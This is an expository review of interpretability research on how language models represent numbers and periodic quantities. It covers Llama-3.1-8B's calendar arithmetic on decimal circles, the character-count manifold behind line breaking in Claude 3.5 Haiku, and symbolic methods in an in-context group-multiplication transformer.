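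A strong wave of period 10 can fail to reveal the last digit. Suppose that a network gives each number from 0 to 99 a single coordinate, the sum of its two digits. Numbers ending in 7 are on average one unit higher than numbers ending in 6, and this pattern produces a peak at period 10. But 13, 22, 31 and 40 all have the coordinate 4, so no probe can tell their last digits apart. A probe can be right about only one number per coordinate, and there are only 19 coordinates, so it can get at most 19 of the 100 last digits right. Fu and colleagues prove the general result that a linear probe needs a peak to do better than guessing, but even an arbitrarily large peak doesn't guarantee that it will do noticeably better.

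They then altered the training text to see what makes the remainders readable.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each passage | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each passage | 45.0 |
| Cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those of another passage | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

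The peaks remained after every alteration, but whether the remainders could be read depended on which words and numbers occur together. The architecture also mattered. The LSTM did much better once the researchers added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it. The optimiser, which updates the weights, mattered too. Switching from Muon to the more common AdamW lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 72, but raised that of another architecture, Mamba-2, from 77 to 80.

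Fu and colleagues trained networks only on sums and found that how the numbers were divided affected what the networks learned. The tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the network processes, cut long numbers into blocks of three digits. Each block of the answer is then the sum of two blocks plus any carry, modulo 1,000, so the network has to perform modular addition. On sums of numbers with up to nine digits, the networks learned remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number fitted into one block, the task did not require modular addition, and how well the networks learned the remainders varied with the optimiser and the random seed.

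The researchers also wrote the numbers in other bases. In base 15, the networks learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than guessing. The base 16 result is surprising because 2, 4 and 8 all divide 16. Fu and colleagues point out that addition modulo 10 splits into two independent problems, modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 splits similarly, but addition modulo 16 doesn't split.

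The periods therefore reflect decimal notation more than addition. Adding 10 to a number leaves its last digit unchanged, so the last digits have the symmetry of a ten-step cycle. The Fourier modes of that cycle have periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, and Zhou and colleagues found four of the five.

### Six months after August

A language model could thus answer a calendar question with either a circle of months, which has period 12, or the circles for decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and on plain sums of numbers up to 100. They showed that it adds with the decimal circles.

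Their first tool was distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Ordinary patching replaces a whole activation, which may contain the starting month, the offset and much else. Distributed alignment search looks for a small set of directions that contains just one of these quantities:

1. The researchers state which quantity they are looking for, such as the starting month.
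2. They take two questions and replace the first question's coordinates along k directions with those of the second. If R is the matrix whose columns are these directions, the activation h₁ becomes h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁).
3. They work out what the model should answer if only the chosen quantity had changed.
4. They adjust the directions, leaving the model itself alone, until the model gives that answer as often as possible. They then measure the success rate on new pairs of questions.

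For example, the first question might be "one month after July" and the second "three months after January". The correct answers are August and April.

| Quantity taken from the second question | Resulting calculation | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting month | January plus one | February |
| Offset | July plus three | October |
| Answer | none, since the answer is copied | April |

At the end of the question, the information that the researchers could swap changed abruptly in layer 18 of the model's 32. Just before that layer's MLP, they could swap the starting month with 93% success using only eight directions, and the offset with 98% success using eight others. Just after the MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could now swap the answer with 85% success. The weekday and hour questions showed the same pattern. The researchers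 could also first swap the answer to a plain sum in this layer, which suggests that one mechanism serves all four tasks.

The search optimises the directions for success, so a high success rate is weaker evidence than it would be for directions chosen in advance. The new pairs also reused the same limited set of questions. A patch can also create activations unlike any the network produces by itself, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines. Feucht and colleagues' next experiment is more convincing because they hadn't optimised any directions for it.

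They patched activations between calendar questions and plain sums. The rotation and addition hypotheses predict different results here, because numbers that differ by a multiple of a circle's period fall on the same point.

| Number | Period 12 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60° | 144° | 72° | 36° |
| 14 | 60° | 288° | 144° | 252° |
| 26 | 60° | 72° | 216° | 108° |
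| 114 | 180° | 288° | 144° | 252° |

If the model rotated the circle of months, "six months after August" and "one month after January" would produce the same angle, since both answers are February. If it instead adds 6 and 8 (August's number) on decimal circles, it should represent the sum as 14, distinct from 2.

The model's activations contained the total. When the researchers patched activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14 (8 for August plus 6). Questions with the same correct month but different totals, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different answers. Across the month questions, the model gave the predicted total more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds when it reasons about months. This also makes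 sense geometrically, because every period they found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) divides 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle.

Patching also worked in the other direction. Inserting the activation for 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. The success rate was at least 40% for all three kinds of calendar question, and for months it was close to the model's normal accuracy.

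The circle that the rotation hypothesis requires appears too late. Linear probes detected the circle of starting months at the month's position throughout the model. At the end of the question, where the addition happens, they couldn't reliably detect a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25.

A rotation would work equally well from any starting month, but Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered every month question whose total was at most 12 and only 55% of the others. Large offsets explain only part of this gap. The reported accuracies imply that even when the offset was at most twelve months, the model correctly answered only about two thirds of the questions that pass December.

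### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then used Fourier analysis to find out how layer 18 adds. They trained linear probes on plain sums to read the cosine and sine of the total for each period from 1 to 150. The probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and gave a strong but less sharp signal around 50 and 100. The same probes showed circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the activations for months, weekdays and hours.

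These directions affect the model's answers. For "four months after March", the total is 7, so the answer is July. Setting the circles to the angles for 6 should change it to June, and on average such changes did shift the model's answers to the intended month. However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their usual size, and the method largely failed on some questions, including "three months after January". Later layers therefore seem to rely on other information as well.

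Next, they searched the layer-18 MLP for neurons whose output lies mostly in the directions that contain the answer to a sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in the block. This table shows the model's accuracy in per cent after they switched off either these neurons or all the others.

| Task | Normal | 28 neurons off | All others off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
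| Months, offsets up to 12 | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays, offsets up to 7 | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Hours, offsets up to 24 | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

The 28 neurons account for most of this block's contribution to all four tasks. But accuracy without them is still well above chance, so other parts of the model must also contribute. The list may be missing some neurons with long periods, because when the other neurons were turned off, most of the extra addition errors involved two large numbers.

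The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activity repeats with its group's period as the total increases, and its output lies mainly in the plane of the circle with that period. Within a group, each neuron contributes an arrow in this plane, and for any question the arrows add up to one that points roughly at the total's angle. In "four hours after 18:00", for example, the sum of the period-5 arrows points roughly at the angle for 22, which is also the angle for 2.

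The clock account requires this structure, but a loose collection of rules doesn't. Individual neurons still look like the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described. One neuron is active when an even and an odd number add up to an odd total, and another when two even numbers add up to an even total. Switching off just these two made the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer with the wrong parity.

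The neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are also well suited to the multiplication that the clock algorithm needs, because each one computes two values from its input and multiplies them. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset. In one period-5 neuron, the first value responds to hours divisible by five, and the second to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Kantamneni and Tegmark had suspected that this type of neuron made their account fit Llama less well.

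The calendar's symmetry thus led to a correct prediction about the shape of the month representations but a wrong one about the algorithm. Llama-3.1-8B adds angles on circles that come from decimal notation. Feucht and colleagues could still find this with Fourier analysis because they tested every period up to 150, not just the calendar's period.

### How both results can be true

Engels and colleagues showed that changing a point on the circle changes the answer, and Feucht and colleagues showed that the addition doesn't take place on that circle. These results concern different stages of the computation. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the name of the day or month, and the effect faded once attention had copied the information to the end of the question, in layers 15 to 17. The addition that Feucht and colleagues studied happens after the copying.

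The simplest account that fits both has four steps. The model identifies the month as August from its position on the circle, converts August to 8, adds 6 using the decimal circles to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. Since the answers are also months, they end up on their own circle, which Engels and colleagues found in layer 25 of Mistral. On this account, the second circle results from the calculation and plays no part in it.

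The same distinction applies to the evidence from steering. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits smooth curves to the activations for weekdays and months in Llama-3.1-8B and recommends steering along them. Gupta and colleagues saw step-like changes when they steered in an early layer, but fairly smooth changes in layer 28. The model has finished the addition by layer 28, so smooth steering there is evidence about how it represents an answer it has already computed.

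The reconciliation has two weak points. First, Feucht and colleagues looked for the circle of answers only in the five largest principal components. In Mistral, that circle became visible only after Engels and colleagues subtracted the effects of the two inputs, so the probes could have missed a faint circle in layer 18 of Llama. Even if they did, the patching results would still show that the total is present as an ordinary number. Second, the model might rotate the circle of months as well as adding numbers. With the 28 neurons turned off, it still answered 37% of the month questions correctly, and nobody has shown where those answers come from.

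### What remains open

Feucht and colleagues traced the mechanism in one model, while Engels and colleagues ran their interventions on two others. Mistral may work differently. According to the errors that Engels and colleagues list, it missed 6 of the 66 month questions that stay within the year and 13 of the 78 that pass December, a much smaller difference than in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama 3 8B, a close relative of that model, missed only one of these 144 questions, so the trouble with passing December probably also depends on the wording and the scoring. Nobody has patched between sums and calendar questions in Mistral, which would directly test whether it works differently.

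The evidence is also less tidy for weekdays than for months. If Monday is 1, "three days after Friday" should give a total of 8, but patching into a sum tended to produce numbers 4 too high. Feucht and colleagues therefore counted Monday as 5 in the patching experiments. For steering, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They chose both numberings after seeing the data and say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The model's answers to weekday questions clearly depend on the 28 neurons, but it is less certain that the model adds the numbers one would expect.

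All the questions asked for a date after a starting point. Counting backwards ("four months before July") or finding the interval between two dates might involve other mechanisms.

The last step, from 14 to February, is still unexplained, and many of the model's mistakes seem to arise there. When Feucht and colleagues patched from month questions the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the correct total appeared in 63% of cases. In that example, the model had reached 30 but couldn't convert it to June.

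## Counting characters to break lines in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it does calendar arithmetic using other circles. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, by contrast, the curved representation appears at the step where the model computes line breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced this mechanism from the first layer to the output in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025.

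Emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width, so a model trained on them has to predict where lines end. This is easy for someone who can see the page, but a language model receives only a list of tokens, without their lengths. One test prompt has lines of up to 50 characters and stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

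The model therefore has to count the characters since the last break, infer the line width from earlier lines, calculate the remaining space and compare it with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

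### A curve for the count

The model represents the character count along a curve rather than a single direction, even though a linear probe can predict the count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985. The researchers averaged the residual stream over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 vectors. The top six principal components capture 95% of the variance of these vectors. In the first three components, the vectors form a twisting curve that resembles a helix.

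The researchers found ten sparse features that each respond to a different range of character counts, and these overlapping ranges cover the same curve. One feature is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The ranges get wider as the count increases, so the model represents long lines less precisely.

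Attention heads in the first two layers build this curve. Each head roughly estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Five heads in that layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the two layers reach 0.97.

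Two interventions show that the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. Deleting it in one early layer greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. In the aluminum prompt, the researchers replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for other counts, changing only these six dimensions. This changed whether the model started a new line.

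### Why the curve ripples

The vectors for nearby counts are similar. As two counts move further apart, the cosine similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then becomes positive again, so a chart of all the pairwise similarities has faint stripes on either side of the diagonal. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing", after a similar effect in signal processing.

Ringing appears when a set of vectors has too few dimensions for the similarities it should have. Suppose we want twelve vectors around a circle, each with a similarity of 0.5 to its two neighbours and 0 to all the others. This similarity matrix is circulant, so its eigenvectors are Fourier modes. With only five dimensions, the best approximation keeps the five modes with the largest eigenvalues, which are the constant and the sine and cosine waves with one and two cycles. After we rescale the vectors to length one, their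 similarities are as follows.

| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended similarity | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity in five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Fast waves keep a peak narrow by cancelling the slow waves away from the peak. Without them, the peak gets wider and the slow waves remain visible as ripples.

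But ringing doesn't require exact waves. In a simulation, Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours in the sequence on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve that also showed ringing. Ringing is therefore evidence that the model has packed many distinguishable values into a few dimensions, but it is weak evidence for a particular symmetry.

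Packing the counts onto a rippled curve makes sense for this task because it separates neighbouring counts while keeping all the vectors at similar lengths. A separate dimension for every count would use 150 dimensions. On a single straight axis, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the vectors for large counts were very long.

### Sliding one curve along another

At each line break, the model stores the width of the line that just ended as a point on a second curve. To detect the end of the current line, it has to compare a point on this curve with a point on the curve for the current character count.

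An attention head can make this comparison. It multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix to get a query, and the vectors at earlier positions by another to get keys. It then reads mostly from the positions whose keys have the largest inner products with the query. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

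In a simplified version of this mechanism with a single circle, each number n sits at an angle of 2n degrees, so the count 42 is at 84° and the width 50 is at 100°. Without rotation, the inner product would be largest when the count equals the width, which is too late to be useful. If the head first rotates the counts by 16°, 42 moves to the angle for 50, and the inner product peaks when eight characters remain. The same rotation moves 72 to 80 and 112 to 120, so one fixed matrix works for every line width.

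The real curve has several waves, and the matrix has to rotate each by a different angle. If a wave advances k degrees per character, sliding the curve by s characters rotates that wave by ks degrees. The representation is therefore equivariant to shifts of the count. Most rippled curves, including those in the simulation, lack this property, so the sliding is more specific evidence for Fourier modes than the ringing.

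A single straight axis wouldn't work here, because the product of a count and a width keeps growing instead of peaking where the two match. Shift symmetry leads to waves only if the vectors must also stay at similar lengths. Without that condition, the curve (1, n, n²) is another option, since a matrix can slide it along itself, but its vectors get much longer as n increases.

The measurements fit this account closely. Before the head's matrices act, the directions for a count and a width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity reaches almost 1 for the best-matching pairs, in which the width is slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer produces almost no such pattern.

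One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain, because its response rises and then falls. In the one-circle example, the inner product is the same with 5 characters remaining as with 11, and one of Haiku's heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. The model uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, each most sensitive over a different range. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but together the outputs form a curve along which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Two principal components capture 92% of the curve's variance. Deleting the plane they span again mainly affected line breaks, and replacing the vector for one number of remaining characters with the vector for another changed the prediction in the aluminum prompt.

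### Does the next word fit?

Late in the network, the model combines the space remaining on the line with the length of the word it is about to write. It represents these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions. If we plot one horizontally and the other vertically, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't, so the last step needs only a weighted sum and a threshold.

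The researchers fitted such a boundary to average activations and tested it on real text. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen token before a line break scored higher than a randomly chosen token elsewhere 91% of the time. Some errors arise because the model doesn't always predict the right word. The explanation is also incomplete for words made of several tokens, because the next token alone doesn't give the word's full length.

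### Found first, explained afterwards

Nobody predicted the curve in Haiku from a symmetry. Gurnee and colleagues first tried one-dimensional probes and patching, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They then traced which sparse features influenced the prediction of a line break. Because several counting features were often active at once, Gurnee and colleagues suspected a curve. They plotted it and worked out why it ripples.

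They did make one successful prediction. After finding the first boundary head, they reasoned that there had to be others, because a single head couldn't produce enough curvature in its output. Chris Olah, one of the researchers, had already predicted the ripples for such representations in general, and Liv Gorton had observed them in the curve detectors of InceptionV1.

Karkada and colleagues later developed a theory of rippled open curves, citing the line-breaking study as one of their motivations. Their theorem gives the right kind of shape, but it doesn't directly explain this case because it concerns how often words occur together, and a position such as "42 characters into the line" isn't a word in the text.

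The task itself is a more natural source of symmetry. Adding ten characters to both the current line and the maximum width leaves the remaining space unchanged, so the decision should also stay the same. This shift symmetry holds only over a finite range, because a count can't go below zero and lines have a limited length. It would explain why the two curves have matching shapes and why one matrix can align them. Gurnee and colleagues show that a Fourier construction has the required sliding property, but they don't derive the learned curve from the task's symmetry.

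Fourier modes fit well but not perfectly, explaining at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. The researchers attribute the gap to the features' ranges, which widen as the character count grows. If the model represents counts near 120 more coarsely than counts near 20, a shift of five characters doesn't have the same effect at both.

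The helix also doesn't seem to repeat. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which used lines of up to 150 characters, found that the curve makes one turn in about 155 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. That is almost exactly the range the researchers averaged over. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested higher counts in Llama-3.1-8B. An ideal helix with this period explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300, because the curve didn't make a second turn in the same three dimensions. This looks more like a slow wave on a line with two ends than a cycle with a fixed period.

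### How strong is the evidence that the model uses the geometry?

Replacing the vector for one count with the vector for another shows that the model uses the count, but not that it uses the curve, because the same intervention would work if later layers treated the 150 vectors as separate labels. The evidence that it uses the curve comes from the boundary heads, whose weights perform the rotation that the comparison requires and which respond at the distances that the rotation predicts. A further test would be to change a head's rotation by a few characters and see whether the model's line breaks move by the same amount.

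Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to create errors. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, also attend to the symbol "@@". In files that record changes to code, this symbol marks a place where a new count may need to start. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt disrupted the predicted line break, although the line length was the same. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and the strings that the counting heads attended to more tended to disrupt the prediction more. This confirms which heads matter but provides little evidence about the shape of the curve.

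The evidence for the exact shape is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. Todd and colleagues measured how many characters too early the model broke lines. At a width of 150, deleting the top three principal components of the count vectors increased this error from an average of 7.6 characters to 22.5, while deleting random directions had no effect. But deleting the three directions they fitted to an ideal helix had little effect at widths up to 150.

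They also trained small additions to the model's weights to bring the representation closer to various target shapes, without training on the line breaks themselves.

| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| The count itself, read by a linear probe | 7.9 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| Correct line breaks (ordinary training) | 4.6 |

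Most of the improvement came from making the count clearer, and the helix added little. When the researchers copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error was still 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside those three directions. The target shape mattered more in their experiment with months, where accuracy rose from 36% to 73% with decimal circles but only to 60% with evenly spaced points on a line.

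The rotation of one curve against another also occurs in a different model. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and found three attention heads that respond as the end approaches. The same heads help the model predict the length of a random string after two others of the same length. Their keys represent the target length and their queries represent the current position, on aligned curves with ringing. When they replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end correspondingly early.

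Not every ordered quantity has such a curve. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three open models. The averages for bracket depth and table columns varied mainly along one direction, but those for the size of numbers needed four or five dimensions and showed no clear order. A single unusual value could account for much of the variance in the bracket averages, because in the model they plotted, depth 0 stood apart while depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical directions. They tested only whether probes could read these quantities, so their results don't show whether the models use the geometry.

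## Group tasks with symbols whose meaning changes

In the networks trained on modular addition and permutations, each symbol had a fixed meaning. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Algebra*) trained a transformer to multiply group elements but reassigned the symbols in every sequence, so the network had to infer each symbol's meaning from the prompt. Although the group structure was still exact, they report that the network learned symbolic methods, such as copying and elimination, instead of Fourier geometry.

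### New symbols in every sequence

Each training sequence lists 200 facts such as "pf = p", which means that the product of p and f is p. The facts come from cyclic groups with 3 to 10 elements and from the groups of rotations and reflections of a triangle, a square and a pentagon. For each sequence, a program picks one or more of these groups, with at most 16 elements in total, and gives each element a random letter from a set of 16.

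One of the researchers' examples, without its repeated facts, is:

pf = p, ee = n, ae = f, pp = e, pn = f, pe = ?

These letters behave like numbers added modulo 5, with f = 0, p = 1, e = 2, a = 3 and n = 4, so the answer is a. In the next sequence, p might be a reflection of a square.

It is possible to answer many questions without identifying the group. This table shows five questions that one could ask after the same facts.

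| Question | Method | Answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| pf | Verbatim copying | p | The list contains pf = p. |
| np | Commutative copying | f | The list contains pn = f. |
| af | Identity recognition | a | Since pf = p, multiplying by f changes nothing. |
| pe | Cancellation | a | The facts rule out the other four letters. |
| an | Associativity | e | Since n = ee, an = (ae)e = fe = e. |

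Cancellation works because every element appears exactly once in each row and column of a group's multiplication table, as in a sudoku. For the product pe, the facts pf = p, pp = e and pn = f rule out p, e and f, which already appear in the row for p, and ee = n rules out n, which already appears in the column for e, so pe must be a.

The main network has four layers, each with eight attention heads. Near the end of a sequence, it could answer about 90% of the questions by copying, so Todd and colleagues tested it on questions where neither the fact nor its reverse appeared earlier. Its accuracy on these stayed low early in training, then rose abruptly to nearly 100% for sequences with enough facts. It did about as well on three eight-element groups that were not in its training data.

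### How the network finds the answer

A single head does most of the copying. The researchers took its output from a sequence where copying works and inserted it into one where copying doesn't. This raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head also does commutative copying, with an effect of 0.48.

This head copies even when the order of multiplication matters. In the groups with reflections, when the head found a reversed fact, the letter it favoured was right only 32.5% of the time, so other parts of the network have to correct it.

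Two heads together answer questions that contain the identity, the element that changes nothing. For the question af, one head raises the scores of both a and f. The other, the copying head, finds earlier facts that show f is the identity and lowers f's score, which leaves a as the answer.

The first principal component of the last attention layer's output separates these questions from all others, whatever the letters and the group. When the researchers pushed the activations for ordinary questions along this direction, the network answered with one of the question's own two letters 99.2% of the time, but gave both letters nearly equal scores. When they also added a false fact that made the left letter look like the identity, the network chose the right letter 96.1% of the time. With the false fact about the right letter instead, it chose the left one 79.6% of the time.

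For cancellation, the network represents two sets of letters: those that belong to the same group as the letters in the question, and those that the facts have ruled out. Todd and colleagues searched for a subspace for each set, using a method similar to distributed alignment search. Swapping the coordinates in the first subspace between two sequences produced the expected answer 99.8% of the time. Swapping those in the second subspace worked almost as well when they excluded questions with the identity, which the network seems to handle separately.

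The search optimised both subspaces for this test, but the attention patterns give some independent support. One head attends mainly to the answers of facts with the same left letter as the question, and another to the answers of facts with the same right letter. Both heads lower the scores of the letters they attend to.

### How much the methods explain

The researchers wrote a program for each method and ran them in order, each on the questions the earlier ones couldn't solve. The table gives the percentage of questions solved, averaged over sequences of different lengths (the area under the curve).

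| Method | Training questions | Questions that copying can't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 67.9 | – |
| Commutative copying | 12.1 | – |
| Identity recognition | 4.2 | 28.7 |
| Cancellation | 2.7 | 39.1 |
| Associativity | 3.6 | 16.9 |
| All methods | 90.4 | 84.7 |
| Network's accuracy | 92.4 | 87.3 |

The totals are close to the network's accuracy, but they count every question a method could solve, whether or not the network uses that method. This matters most for associativity. On questions built so that associativity gives the answer, the network was right about 60% of the time after 50 facts and 40% after 200, and the researchers did not trace how it solves them. The other methods cover only 67.8% of the uncopyable questions, so at least 19.5 percentage points of the network's 87.3% accuracy must come from something else. Some of this may be guessing, because a guess is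 right half the time when cancellation leaves two candidates.

The evidence for cancellation is stronger. A quasigroup is a multiplication table in which every element appears once in each row and column, but associativity may fail. The network had never seen quasigroups and correctly answered at most half of the questions about them whose answers it couldn't copy. But when cancellation left only one possible answer, its accuracy reached 100% after about 50 facts. An algorithm based on irreps couldn't explain this success, because such an algorithm requires associativity.

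### What relabelling rules out

The natural hypothesis from symmetry was that this network, like the earlier ones, would use the irreps of its groups. This hypothesis may have failed because it left out a second symmetry. If we exchange p and n throughout a sequence, we get another valid and almost equally likely sequence, and p and n are exchanged in the right answer too. The same is true of any permutation of the 16 letters. Todd and colleagues point out that the network can't store solutions in its embeddings, but they don't derive this from a symmetry.

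Because of this relabelling symmetry, every pair of different letters has the same co-occurrence statistics across all the training sequences, so the co-occurrence matrix has one number on its diagonal and another everywhere else. Apart from the constant pattern, all its eigenvectors share a single eigenvalue. No plane stands out, so the method from the seasons example predicts that the letters' fixed vectors will be 16 equally distant points. A circle would also have nothing to encode, since a letter such as p has no permanent place in any group.

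But relabelling rules out only a code that is fixed before the network reads the prompt. In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) studied models that give a text the same probability after any one-to-one replacement of its symbols, so that "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" are equally likely. To train one, they gave every character a new random vector in each sequence. After 511 characters, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next character, was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. When the text was in a substitution cipher, a small nonlinear probe could identify the real characters from the activations with 99.6% precision by the end of the sequence, so the model had built a code for the characters from context.

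Todd and colleagues don't report a Fourier analysis of the algebra network's later layers, so the network might likewise place p, e, a and n around a circle after processing enough facts. But their interventions make it unlikely that the network needs such a circle for copying, identity recognition or cancellation.

### Would the right symmetry have been enough?

Under relabelling symmetry, the method for finding an answer can depend only on which positions contain the same letter. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) analyses simple tasks of this kind, such as deciding whether two symbols are the same, and tests networks on symbols that were absent from training. All five algebra methods meet the restriction. Identity recognition, for instance, looks for a fact whose answer matches one of its two inputs. The symmetry rules out methods that give each letter a fixed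 meaning, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining methods a network learns. A program that tried every possible multiplication table would also meet the restriction, as would a Fourier algorithm that worked out the group from the prompt.

Symmetry under relabelling restricts how the network can represent sets of letters. Suppose the network has one vector per letter and relabelling permutes these vectors. The rearrangements of 16 letters form a group, and its irreducible representations imply that the vectors are either all the same or span 15 or 16 dimensions. Todd and colleagues, who did not make this calculation, tried subspaces of 2 to 32 dimensions and found that about 16 were enough for each of the two sets in cancellation. The match is only weak evidence for the symmetry argument, because storing a separate yes or no for each of 16 letters would also suggest 16 dimensions.

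A small violation of the symmetry may also have affected what the model learned. The researchers never used the letter a for the identity during training. When they fitted probes to detect whether a letter had been ruled out, the probe for a was right 77% of the time, and the probes for the other letters were right 81% to 87% of the time. They suggest that the missing training cases caused the difference.

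The network learned its methods in a similar order each time it was trained, and the symmetry also doesn't predict this order. The network first learned where the commas and equals signs go, then which letters belong together, then copying, then identity recognition and cancellation, and finally some associativity. This order probably depends on how often each method helps and how hard it is to learn.

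### A ring built from the prompt

Pretrained language models can form a new geometric arrangement while reading a prompt, even for words that already have a meaning. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a ring or a grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of neighbouring pairs from the ring, or a random walk over the grid, and averaged its recent activations for each word. With enough context, the first two principal components of these averages showed the ring or the grid. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on nearly opposite sides of the ring by layer 26.

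The old meanings sometimes remained. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order, the first two components still showed the days in their usual order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

A symmetry hypothesis about the prompt predicts this shape. Park and colleagues measured the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the vectors of words that are neighbours on the graph, and found that it fell as the context grew. They proved that if the vectors minimise this energy without collapsing into too few dimensions, their first two principal components are the slowest-varying non-constant patterns on the graph. On a ring, these are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle around it.

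The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting valid neighbours, so the researchers proposed that the new arrangement makes the predictions possible. A reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, gives a simpler explanation. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about each word to the word after it. Induction heads use this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. In a random walk, that following word is always a valid neighbour.

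The reply tested this on the grid by switching off 32 heads at a time.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Visible |
| Induction heads | about 0.40 | Visible |
| Previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

Switching off 32 random other heads lowered the accuracy only to about 0.85. The visible grid is therefore not enough for good predictions.

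Previous-token heads might produce the grid as a side effect, because they mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours. In a simulation with 16 random vectors, adding the average of the neighbours' vectors to each one was enough to produce a grid. For a random walk around a ring of ten words, this mixing multiplies the part of the vectors that varies as a wave with k cycles around the ring by 1 + cos(36°k), which is 1.81 for one cycle, 1.31 for two and 0.69 for three. Random vectors contain all the waves about equally, so after mixing and centring, the one-cycle waves, which arrange the words in a circle, account for about 60% of the variance.

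This explanation is incomplete, because real heads transform the information they copy, and previous-token heads are active from the start even though the grid becomes clear only after many words. Park and colleagues also found in a preliminary experiment that changing the activations along the first components affected the predictions. But this could happen even if later layers used those components only to identify the current word.

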